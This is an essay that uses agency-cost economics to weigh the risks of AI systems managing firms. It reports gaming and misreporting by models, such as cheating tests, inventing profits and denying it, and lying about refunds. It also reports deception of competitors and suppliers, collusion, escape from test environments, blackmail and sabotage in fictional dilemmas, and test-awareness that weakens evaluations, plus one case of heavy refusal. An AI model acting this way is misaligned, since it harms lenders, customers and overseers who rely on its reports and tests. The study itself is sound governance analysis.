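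Profit can also hide divergence. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version of the simulation, which runs for a year and scores each model by its final bank balance. In a competition between three models in summer 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it got there by pretending to agree on prices with its competitors while secretly charging less, and that it broke 11 agreements. It also gave suppliers false information. Under this scoring, all of this counts as success. A real firm whose manager made price-fixing agreements could face prosecution, and suppliers who discovered the lies might refuse to deal with it.

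One way to separate the two kinds of loss is to state the rule more clearly and see what changes. When Kouremetis spelled out what was forbidden and warned that cheating meant failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Perhaps three-quarters of the cheating came from models that had not treated looking up the answer as forbidden. The rest is harder to explain as misunderstanding, and four models cheated more under the stricter instructions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out anyway. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute that warns of the dangers of AI, cites Thaman's finding that 72 percent of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning.

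### From a test rate to a loss in dollars

A cheating rate is not a residual loss. To get from one to the other, a firm would need to know

annual loss = *N* × *s* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*.

Here *N* is the number of decisions a year, *s* is the share of them that offer a tempting shortcut, and *p* is the rate at which the system takes the shortcut. The firm catches a share *d* of the bad decisions in time, and each one it misses costs it *L* on average. The tests estimate only *p*. In the tests, *s* is much higher than it would be in ordinary work, because a test for cheating needs situations in which cheating is possible.

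Suppose an AI manager makes 2,000 decisions a day, or 730,000 a year, and one in a thousand offers a shortcut. The firm catches half of the bad decisions, and each uncaught one costs $10,000. At Gray Swan's lowest rate, 0.8 percent, the firm loses about $29,000 a year. At the highest, 62.8 percent, it loses about $2.3 million. But if the firm trusts the system with the lowest rate to make larger decisions, and each uncaught bad one costs $1 million, it loses $2.9 million a year, more than it would lose by using the system with the highest rate for small decisions. The British institute similarly warns that the harm could grow even if the cheating rate stays constant, because more capable models may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect.

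The average cost *L* is difficult to estimate because most failures cost little, and a few severe ones can account for most of the total. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents reported online. An AI classifier rated 40.7 percent of them negligible, 38.1 percent minor, 17.1 percent significant and 3.4 percent severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about dramatic failures than dull ones. If these proportions held, and a negligible incident cost a firm nothing, a minor one $500, a significant one $10,000 and a severe one $1 million, the average incident would cost about $36,000, and severe incidents would account for 95 percent of that.

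The accompanying essay of the same title puts the worst losses so far at thousands of dollars and argues that they are small because people still give AI systems small jobs. If that is right, records of past incidents will understate what an AI manager with an executive's powers could lose.

### Loss along a chain of delegation

The figures that Darapaneni and colleagues give for instructions passed from agent to agent, a loss of 14.1 percent over five steps and 26.3 percent over ten, assume that each step loses a share ε = 0.03 of the principal's intent. After *k* steps (1 − ε)^*k* is left, so the chain has lost

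1 − (1 − ε)^*k*.

The formula treats errors at each step as independent, but agents that run on the same model are likely to misread the same instructions. If they all misread the same 3 percent, the chain loses 3 percent however long it is, because every later agent correctly reads whatever the first one did. The average loss is lower than with independent errors, but nobody in the chain will notice it, and it may be concentrated in one part of the business, such as refunds.

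This happened with refunds in *Project Vend*. Anthropic put an AI chief executive above the shop system to stop it from giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the two systems shared many blind spots, as one would expect from systems built on the same model.

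Vaid's results suggest a different problem, that ε may change when an agent works with other agents. If working in a group doubles ε from 3 to 6 percent, five steps lose 26.6 percent, about as much as ten steps lose at 3 percent. A firm that tested each agent alone would not detect this increase.

Agents can also correct errors as an instruction passes down the chain. A human subordinate who receives a strange order often asks whether the boss meant it. If each agent removes half of the new errors by checking its task against the board's original instruction, ε falls to 1.5 percent and the loss over five steps is 7.3 percent. An AI manager may also need fewer steps. For example, it could instruct a buyer directly, where a human chief executive would go through a division head and a regional manager. Human chains lose intent too, and nobody has measured ε for human or AI chains.

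### Small losses and shared failures

Suppose a firm has 200 human purchasing managers, and each has a 2 percent chance of making a $500,000 mistake in a given year. If their mistakes are independent, the firm loses an average of $2 million a year, and loses more than $5 million in only about one year in 400. Suppose the firm then replaces them with 200 copies of one AI system, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that a fault causes every copy to make the mistake. The average loss falls to $1 million a year, but the firm loses $100 million in a single year an average of once every 100 years.

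The AI system is better on average, and shareholders with many other investments might accept the risk, provided the same fault doesn't occur at their other firms in the same year. But the firm would have difficulty knowing that the chance is 1 percent. It sees about four mistakes a year from its human managers and can learn from them, but it will probably see none from the AI system for decades. If the chance of a fault were actually 3 percent, the average loss would be $3 million, more than with the human managers, yet the firm would still have a 74 percent chance of going ten years without a failure.

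An incident in July 2026 showed that many agents can go wrong together. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and the company meant to keep them isolated. According to Faisal, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages about ways to deceive the automatic scorer, and agents broke out of the test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that OpenAI's teams had noticed agents breaking out of test environments as early as May.

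The contrast with human managers is one of degree, because human executives also copy one another, as when a whole industry rushes into mergers. Copies of an AI system also have an advantage, because a firm that finds a fault can correct it in all of them at once. How much the firm loses before then depends on how quickly somebody notices the fault.

A firm could limit the damage by using two different models, each for half of its purchasing. If each has a 1 percent chance of a fault and the faults are independent, the average loss is still $1 million a year, but a single fault costs $50 million instead of $100 million. The firm then has to test and supervise two systems. It also gets less protection if the models have similar weaknesses, as they may well if their developers train them in similar ways.

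## Conflict between shareholders and lenders

When a firm borrows, decisions that suit its shareholders can harm its lenders. Jensen and Meckling call the resulting losses the agency costs of debt. An AI manager that served the shareholders perfectly could increase these costs.

### Risks at the lenders' expense

Shareholders have limited liability, so if the firm can't repay its debts, they lose at most the value of their shares. Jensen and Meckling point out that this only shifts the risk to lenders, who charge a higher interest rate for bearing it. They compare an owner with large debts to someone playing poker with borrowed money who can lose only a small stake of his own. They write that nobody will lend $100 million to a firm whose owner has put in $10,000.

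Suppose a firm owes 100 (amounts in this example are in $ millions) and has to choose between two plans that cost the same. The safe plan brings in 110. The risky plan brings in 180 or 20 with equal chance. If it brings in 180, the lenders get their 100 and the shareholders keep 80. If it brings in 20, the lenders get all of it and the shareholders get nothing.

| $ millions, on average | Shareholders | Lenders | Total |
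|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Risky plan | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Change | +30 | −40 | −10 |

The shareholders gain 30 from a plan that makes the firm worth 10 less. In Jensen and Meckling's general formula, the shareholders' gain equals the lenders' loss minus the fall in the firm's total value, here 40 − 10.

Lenders who expect the risky plan won't lend 100 for a promise of 100. Ignoring ordinary interest, they need a promise of 180, because an equal chance of 180 and 20 is worth 100 on average. That leaves nothing for the shareholders, who would have had 10 if they could have convinced the lenders that the firm would keep to the safe plan. So the shareholders bear the loss, much as the founder who sells shares bears the cost of his future perks. *On Defining the Agency Costs of Debt* reports that later economists disputed this. Barnea, Haugen and Senbet argued in 1981 that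 the lenders bear the loss, and Roberts and Viscione argued in 1984 that the two sides share it. Whoever bears it, the firm is worth 10 less.

Jensen and Meckling add the costs of monitoring, bonding and bankruptcy. Bankruptcy costs may be small. Jensen and Meckling cite a study of 11 railroad bankruptcies in which legal and professional fees averaged 2.5 percent of the firm's value three years earlier. They also quote the economists Fama and Miller, who thought the conflict was probably unimportant in practice, since most investments that raise a firm's value also make its debts safer. Jensen and Meckling reply that this is an empirical question.

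### A manager with no job to lose

A human chief executive has a personal reason to choose the safe plan, because he could lose his job if the firm fails. Suppose he owns 1 percent of the shares and the job is worth 5 to him. The risky plan raises the value of his shares by 0.3 on average, but it also gives him a 50 percent chance of losing the job, which is an expected loss of 2.5. He would need to own more than 8.3 percent of the shares to prefer the risky plan. Jensen and Meckling note in a footnote that if lenders can dismiss the managers of a bankrupt firm, managers may avoid risks that would benefit the shareholders. The same caution makes him turn down good projects, but here it saves the lenders 40.

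An AI manager that places no value on its job doesn't have that reason to avoid risk. If it does exactly what the shareholders want after the firm has borrowed, it will choose the risky plan, and lenders who know this will charge more for the loan.

Debt also becomes less useful for disciplining the manager. Grossman and Hart (1982), in *Corporate Financial Structure and Managerial Incentives*, studied how the threat of bankruptcy gives managers a reason to run a company well. That threat has no effect on a manager that is indifferent to bankruptcy. Such a manager does save the firm a little money, because firms in danger of bankruptcy have to pay human executives extra for the risk of unemployment.

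A far-sighted AI manager might choose the safe plan anyway. If the firm borrows every year on these terms, its shareholders make 10 a year for as long as lenders trust it. One gamble would gain them 30, but if lenders then stopped trusting the firm, the shareholders would lose 10 a year from then on, which is worth 125 at 8 percent interest. This restraint may be weaker if many firms use the same model, because lenders could judge all of them by the few that gamble. A firm that expects distrust whatever it does has less to gain from choosing the safe plan.

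Concern for future loans also fades when the firm is about to fail. Suppose the firm owes lenders 100 and the safe plan would bring in only 90, leaving shareholders with nothing. They would prefer a plan with a 10 percent chance of 120 and a 90 percent chance of 30, which would give them 2 on average but lower the firm's expected value from 90 to 39. A human manager would probably choose the risky plan too, since he would certainly lose his job under the safe one. His caution protects lenders only while the firm is healthy, so replacing him with an AI matters most to lenders in healthy firms.

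A manager can gamble for a long time before anyone notices. If a company makes only fair bets, which gain nothing on average, and can stake only its own money, its chance of multiplying that money by *r* before going bankrupt is at most 1/*r*, or 10 percent for a tenfold gain. *With Leverage, the Gambler is Not the One Who Gets Ruined* (2026) shows that if the company can bet *L* times its own money, the best achievable chance is about *r*^(−1/*L*). With *L* = 20, that is 89 percent for a tenfold gain and 50 percent for a millionfold one. Years of high profits at a heavily indebted firm are therefore weak evidence that its manager, human or AI, is any good.

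### Covenants, records and objectives

Lenders protect themselves with covenants, conditions in the loan contract that restrict things like dividends and further borrowing. Jensen and Meckling doubted that covenants could ever give full protection. The covenants would have to cover most of the firm's operations in great detail, and because managers are always making new decisions, the lenders would almost have to run the firm themselves.

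A firm with an AI manager can write covenants into the system's permissions. Payment software could block dividends whenever the firm's assets fell below 120 percent of its debts, whereas a lender now might learn of a breach from the next quarterly accounts. If software costing 1 could guarantee the safe plan, the firm would be worth 109, and the shareholders would keep 9 instead of nothing. They should be willing to pay up to 10 for the guarantee.

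Software can't easily distinguish the safe plan from the risky one, because both cost the same and the difference is in a forecast that the AI manager may have written itself.

Limiting the size of each bet may not be enough either. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) reports an experiment in which LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small and now old model, played a slot machine with $100. With a fixed stake of $70, it usually stopped after its first loss and went bankrupt in 2 percent of games. When it could choose a new stake each round, up to the same $70, it went bankrupt in 85 percent. Raising the limit to $100 made little difference. For a manager like this, a covenant requiring the lender's consent to new bets after a loss would help more than a lower cap. Larger models may not chase losses this way, but a lender would want to check whether they do.

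Permissions that are too strict can also reduce the firm's value. Suppose a third plan would bring in 150 or 90 with equal chance. It is worth 120 on average, more than the safe plan, but the lenders would get only 95 of that. Lenders with a veto would block it, and the firm would lose 10 by taking too little risk. Jensen and Meckling saw this danger and assumed that contracts would strictly limit the lenders' rights.

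Permissions also can't make a manager act. Suppose a firm owes 100, has assets worth 80, and could add 20 to their value with a repair that costs 15. If the shareholders have to provide the 15, a manager acting for them won't ask for it, because the lenders would get the whole 20. Jensen and Meckling credit the economist Stewart Myers with pointing out this problem.

Lenders can instead demand access to the AI manager's records. In the 1976 paper, a manager agrees to publish audited reports because he already collects the figures and can supply them more cheaply than lenders could. A lender to an AI-managed firm could read the AI's log every day, along with the board's instructions to it. But the lender should get the financial figures from the firm's bank, because the AI may misreport them. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), four models worked as the financial manager of a company that had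 two profitable years followed by three years of losses. All four reported the profitable years correctly but sometimes invented a profit in the bad years. Three of them denied changing the data when the experimenters confronted them with evidence.

The most direct solution is to have the AI manager maximise the value of the whole firm, including its debt, instead of the value of its shares. It would then choose the safe plan over the risky one, and the third plan over both. Shareholders should want this objective before they borrow, because it gets them cheaper loans. Once they have the money, they would gain 30 by switching back to share value, and with an AI manager the switch might take one edit to a file. Lenders can rely on the objective only if the firm needs their consent to change it.

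### What language models do with other people's money

In an early experiment, *Chat Bankman-Fried*, Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues (2024) had 12 models play the chief executive of a firm modelled on FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. The head of trading asked to use customers' money to cover a loan. Across 500 runs each, o1-preview agreed 10 percent of the time and GPT-4o almost every time, and nine of the 12 models agreed in at least three-quarters of runs. Many treated the breach of trust as one more risk to weigh against the gains. Central Banking's *‘Chat Bankman-Fried’ has poor grasp of governance* reports that the models took more risk when the firm had governance structures, whereas a lender would hope they took less.

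Some newer models still behave badly towards a firm's creditors. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models that were told to protect a company's profitability and then instructed to help conceal fraud and violence. Twelve complied in at least half of the runs. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was one of the four that resisted. It had agreed to misuse customers' money in 76 percent of Biancotti and colleagues' runs, however, so a model that refuses to hide a crime may still fail to recognise one.

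Customers waiting for a refund are creditors too. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, by the makers of the vending machine simulation, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had lied about paying refunds and that Opus 4.8 did not. But the improvement may not have lasted. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

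Jensen and Meckling's problem can arise even with an honest manager, if that manager likes gambles whose losses fall on someone else. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) offered gambles to 20 models and 360 people, and compared their choices with those of a hypothetical player who always picks the option with the highest average payoff. Leading models trained in mathematical reasoning matched this player closely, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. The correlation for people was 0.14, but the experimenters had chosen the gambles to draw people away from that rule.

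*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026) found that newer models also mostly choose by average payoff, with some exceptions. In one test, models chose between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens and a certain number of tokens. Claude Opus 5 switched to the certain amount at about 9.1 tokens when playing for itself and about 8.0 when playing for a human. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 switched at 9.5 in both cases, which is as close to risk-neutral as whole tokens allow. Leading models also became more cautious as the stakes rose. When the gamble's average payoff was $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol would give up about 8 percent of it to avoid the gamble, and Sonnet 5 about 24 percent.

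GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 were much more cautious than usual when they invested a teachers' pension fund. Opus 5 argued that pensions are fixed promises and that a shortfall would hurt people with little capacity to absorb it. A lender would want a manager to think about debt in much the same way. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, often wouldn't choose, and refused 69 percent of the time when the tokens were for a human.

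Caution on this scale would not protect the lenders in the example. The risky plan gives the shareholders 40 on average and the safe plan gives them 10, so a manager acting only for them would have to mark the gamble down by more than 75 percent to prefer the safe plan. Sonnet 5 marked its gamble down by 24 percent, although that gamble had a narrower spread. A manager with no caution at all would choose the safe plan if it counted the lenders' money as well as the shareholders', so whose money it counts matters far more than its attitude to risk.

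A model's caution is also hard to adjust by instruction. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) reports that when researchers used prompts to make GPT-5.5 more or less averse to risk, its investment choices jumped instead of shifting gradually.

Ordinary business instructions can have side effects that lenders would care about. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) reports 3,600 trials in which eight models were shown ambiguous warnings, such as workplace accidents that rose from one to two to four over three quarters while a company expert called them minor. An instruction to maximise profitability cut the share of runs in which the models recommended telling the board from 74.4 to 60.5 percent, and the share in which they dismissed the warning rose by 6.8 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 was unaffected. None of the warnings concerned debt, but early signs that a firm may be unable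 to repay a loan are often just as ambiguous.

Simulations of whole firms give lenders less reason to worry about boldness. The five models in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) made more moderate decisions the more they engaged with conflicting advice. Competence may be the bigger concern. In *CEO Arena* (2026), eight models and a program with fixed rules ran competing companies for 500 simulated days. The program came fourth, ahead of five of the models, and never went bankrupt in its 24 runs. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that four of the six models in a 2025 contest lost part of the $10,000 in real money that each started with, and that ChatGPT lost 63 percent. A firm that lost 63 percent of its assets would be insolvent if it had borrowed more than 37 percent of their original value.

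None of these experiments put a model in charge of an indebted firm, told it to serve the shareholders and offered it a lawful gamble at the lenders' expense. A lender could run that test on the system a borrower proposes to use, with the borrower's instructions. The test should use the amounts the firm intends to borrow, since a model that is risk-neutral with $10 at stake may be cautious with $10 million.

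## Specification and evaluation costs

Specification cost is what the firm spends on stating the objective an AI manager should pursue, and evaluation cost is what it spends on testing whether the system will pursue it. The board has to do this work before the manager gets any authority, and the firm pays at least part of each cost again whenever the system changes version.

### Incomplete contracts and incomplete objectives

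A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation, but nobody manages to write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete but leaves out exceptions the parties intended, such as no delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop and no payment if the peas are rotten. The objectives people give to AI systems have the same defect. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it circled round hitting targets without finishing the race.

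Suppose a board authorises an AI manager to buy companies for up to $50 million each, provided that each company's annual profit is at least a tenth of its price. This mandate will have gaps, for much the same reasons that contracts do. The directors won't think of every situation, such as a company whose largest customer can cancel its contract if the owner changes. They will think of others but decide that a rule isn't worth the lawyer's time. They may care whether the two workforces will get on, but be unable to express this in terms that anyone could check. They may also leave gaps on purpose, intending to revise the mandate after the first few deals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart to each of these reasons in the design of AI systems, and conclude that misstated objectives are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

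A human executive could work with this mandate because he would interpret it using everything else he knows. He knows roughly what competition law forbids, that a board asking for profitable companies doesn't want one under criminal investigation, and that he should ask before buying a business from a director's brother. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that human contracts can be short because law and culture supply the terms the parties left out. They want AI researchers to build systems that can fill gaps in the same way.

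They were writing in 2018 about reward functions, formulas that contain only what a designer puts into them. A language model has learned a great deal about law and business history from its training text, so an AI manager built on one would probably know that customers can cancel contracts after a takeover. The gap is therefore smaller than it was. But a system can know a norm without acting on it. GPT-4 presumably knew that insider trading was wrong when it traded on inside information in the simulated firm.

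Leaving gaps to fill later is also risky. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a system that expects people to rewrite its objective may withhold information to keep the old one. A board that plans to revise the mandate after three deals should therefore not rely on the AI manager's own account of those deals.

### How much to spend on the mandate

A firm can reduce the gaps by paying people to go through past acquisitions, imagine awkward cases and write down what the board would want. Suppose that spending *s* on this leaves a loss of 36/(1 + *s*) from deals the board would not have made, with all amounts in $ millions. The total cost is then

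*s* + 36/(1 + *s*).

One more dollar of spending reduces the loss by 36/(1 + *s*)² dollars, so the firm should stop spending when that reduction falls to one dollar, at *s* = 5.

| Spent on the mandate | Loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 11 | 3 | 14 |

At the best level, the specification cost is 5 and the residual loss is 6. It is easy to count the 6 twice by recording 11 as the cost of an incomplete objective and then adding the bad deals again under residual loss. The original 36 doesn't belong in the accounts, because the firm avoids 30 of it and the other 6 is already counted as residual loss.

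If the loss without any spending is *K* instead of 36, and *K* is more than 1, the best spending is √*K* − 1 and the remaining loss is √*K*. Suppose a human executive's background knowledge reduces *K* to 9. The firm would spend 2 on his mandate and lose 3, for a total of 5. The AI manager would cost 6 more, half of it in specification and half in residual loss. These numbers are invented, but a vendor would remove the whole difference by training the system to have the same background knowledge and use it habitually.

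### Training in place of incentives

Firms deal with gaps in a human executive's instructions partly through his pay. If he owns shares, he has a reason to check for cancellation clauses even if nobody mentioned them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an extreme version of this from economics. If the agent doesn't mind risk and has enough money, the principal can sell him the project for a lump sum and let him keep everything it earns, so he needs no instructions. An AI manager has no money to buy the project, and the project's earnings would give it no reason to choose well.

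The nearest substitute for share options is training, which shapes what the system tends to do before the firm receives it. The vendor pays for training and recovers the cost through its fee. One advantage is that the vendor trains each version once for all its customers, whereas each firm has to pay its executives every year. But a shareholding gives an executive a reason to care about anything that affects the share price, including things nobody foresaw. Training helps in unforeseen situations only if the system applies what it learned to them.

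In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how far good behavior learned in training carries over to other situations. They put older Claude models into fictional dilemmas in which an AI system could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22 percent of runs. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations only reduced the rate to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of examples, in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, reduced it to about 1 percent.

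Training on examples that resembled the test improved the score on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it. A board that sees only a vendor's score on a well-known test can't tell whether the vendor has made the system better or just trained it on similar questions.

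Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations, and it did not carry over well to tasks in which the model used tools and acted by itself. A model that gives a board sensible advice may therefore behave worse as a manager. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, so a firm should test its AI manager under the name it will use.

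In one experiment, broader training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, which is still far too high for an executive. The training used documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should behave, and stories about well-behaved AI systems, but no material that mentioned blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a system from learning to cheat for high scores, and they accept that their audits cannot rule out harmful actions in situations they didn't test. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful. He wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, so attempts to shape a model's character may change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

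So training fills some of the gaps in a mandate, but nobody can yet say which ones. A fall from 22 to 1 percent on three fictional dilemmas doesn't show that a firm's own *K* has fallen in the same proportion. The firm has to test the system on decisions like those the system will make.

### How many trials a firm needs

If a system fails in a share *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this chance drops below 5 percent at *n* = 2,995, so a firm needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that failures are rarer than that. In general, it needs roughly 3/*p* such trials. If one trial fails, the firm needs about 4,700 in total to reach the same confidence for the 1-in-1,000 rate.

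A limit of one failure per 1,000 decisions is lenient for an AI manager that makes 2,000 decisions a day, since it would allow two failures a day. Showing that the manager fails less than once a year would take about 2.2 million trials without a failure.

Small tests can still find common faults. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave to Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. But 43 runs would have had only a 4 percent chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

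Trials become scarce as tasks get longer. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task advanced AI models can complete, has 31 tasks in its test suite that would take a person eight hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. They are mostly software tasks, because success is easy to judge in software. A perfect score on all 31 would justify only 95 percent confidence that the failure rate on such tasks was below about 9 percent. Metavert also notes that the tasks a model completes 80 percent of the time are always much shorter than those it completes half the time, and a board would want a success rate above 80 percent from anyone spending $50 million.

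No such trials exist for strategies that take years to show results. Suppose 500 firms use the same version of an AI manager, each makes one acquisition a year, and an acquisition takes five years to judge. Collecting 3,000 acquisitions would take six years and judging the last of them another five, by which time nobody would be using that version. A simulation can produce 3,000 acquisitions in a week, but the results are useful only to the extent that the simulated companies behave like real ones.

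No board has seen 3,000 trials of a human chief executive either. It has perhaps a dozen of his past deals to examine, but it also has long experience of people with similar careers, and he will be much the same person next year. The board has less of this experience to draw on when it evaluates a new version of an AI manager, so it has to rely more on tests.

### What evaluations cost

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, gives some idea of what expert evaluation costs. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If each costs $400,000 a year including overheads, the labour came to about $210,000. This excludes the computing, which Anthropic provided free, and the time of the roughly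 15 employees METR interviewed. The assessment also covered only one question about one developer, and METR relied on records and interviews without trying out the unreleased models.

Tests can also go wrong, and cleaning up costs money. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident with Mythos 5 and assigned several teams to secure them. Anthropic had similar trouble when a partner's misconfigured tests connected Claude models to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. If each review cost ten cents, that step alone would have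 cost $920,000. A firm that tests an AI manager on its real payment system runs a similar risk, so it also needs a separate copy of that system for testing.

Even when trials go smoothly, a firm shouldn't run as many as possible. Suppose each trial costs $200, mostly for someone's time to check the result. The firm thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new version has a fault that appears in 1 decision in 1,000 and would cost $10 million before anyone noticed. If a trial reveals the fault, the firm rejects the version. Without any trials, the expected loss is $1 million. With 3,000 trials, the firm spends $600,000 and reduces the expected loss to about $50,000, a total of $650,000. With 1,600 trials, it spends $320,000 and has an expected loss of about $200,000. That total of $520,000 is about the lowest possible, even though 1,600 trials would miss the fault, if it exists, about one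 time in five. The $320,000 is evaluation cost, and the $200,000 is residual loss.

### Systems that recognise tests

This arithmetic assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96 percent of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

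A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic has a narrower measure, in which an investigator uses readings of the model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the investigator found this in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

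In the worst case, a system behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so only the trials it fails to recognise are informative. If it recognised 96 percent of trials, only 120 of 3,000 clean trials would be informative, and the firm could conclude only that failures were rarer than about 1 in 40. To lower that limit to 1 in 1,000 again, the firm would need 75,000 clean trials. The table repeats the $200-trial example on this assumption.

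| Trials the system recognises | Best number of trials | Evaluation cost | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | $320,000 | $200,000 | $520,000 |
| 43 percent | 1,800 | $360,000 | $360,000 | $720,000 |
| 96 percent | 0 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Once the system recognises more than 80 percent of trials, even the first trial isn't worth $200. The firm then spends nothing on evaluation and faces the whole expected loss again, though it might appear to have saved $320,000.

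The worst case may well be too pessimistic. Recognition can also make a system look worse than it is, because a model that believes nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. In the incidents at Anthropic, Claude had instructions stating that it was in a simulation without internet access. A system that always wonders whether it is being tested will also wonder at work. If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96 percent of tests and 90 percent of real decisions, and misbehaved only when it had no suspicion, it could misbehave in 4 percent of tests and 10 percent of real decisions. Its failure rate at work would be two and a half times the rate in tests. If it suspected a test in only 10 percent of real decisions, the rate at work would be more than 22 times as high. A firm therefore needs to know how often the system suspects a test during ordinary business, as well as the 96 percent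 figure, which covers only tests.

Experts have not settled how much models' ability to recognize tests matters in practice. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers examined the cybersecurity incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether to credit better training or awareness of the test. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Choosing a different vendor may not help much, since Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

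One remedy is to test the AI manager on real business. It could work alongside the human executive for six months and decide every case he decides, while the firm carries out only his decisions. The genuine invoices and suppliers would give the system little reason to suspect a test, although it may realize it is being tested if it can see that nobody follows its orders. This evaluation would be expensive because the firm would pay for two managers during that time. It would also reveal little about acquisitions, which take longer than six months to judge.

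### What an outside evaluator may see and publish

A firm can examine its own settings, but it needs the vendor's help to learn how the system was trained or what the vendor's private tests found. Outside evaluators sometimes get this help. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study earlier that year in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to information those companies had not made public.

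METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic shows what such access can and can't give an outside reader. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of training, and talked to researchers who could explain them. METR controlled its methods and conclusions. But Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems.

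Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from the published text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Brinsa reports that METR told readers they had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

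The arrangement still produced information that the vendor's own publications did not. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read both versions, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

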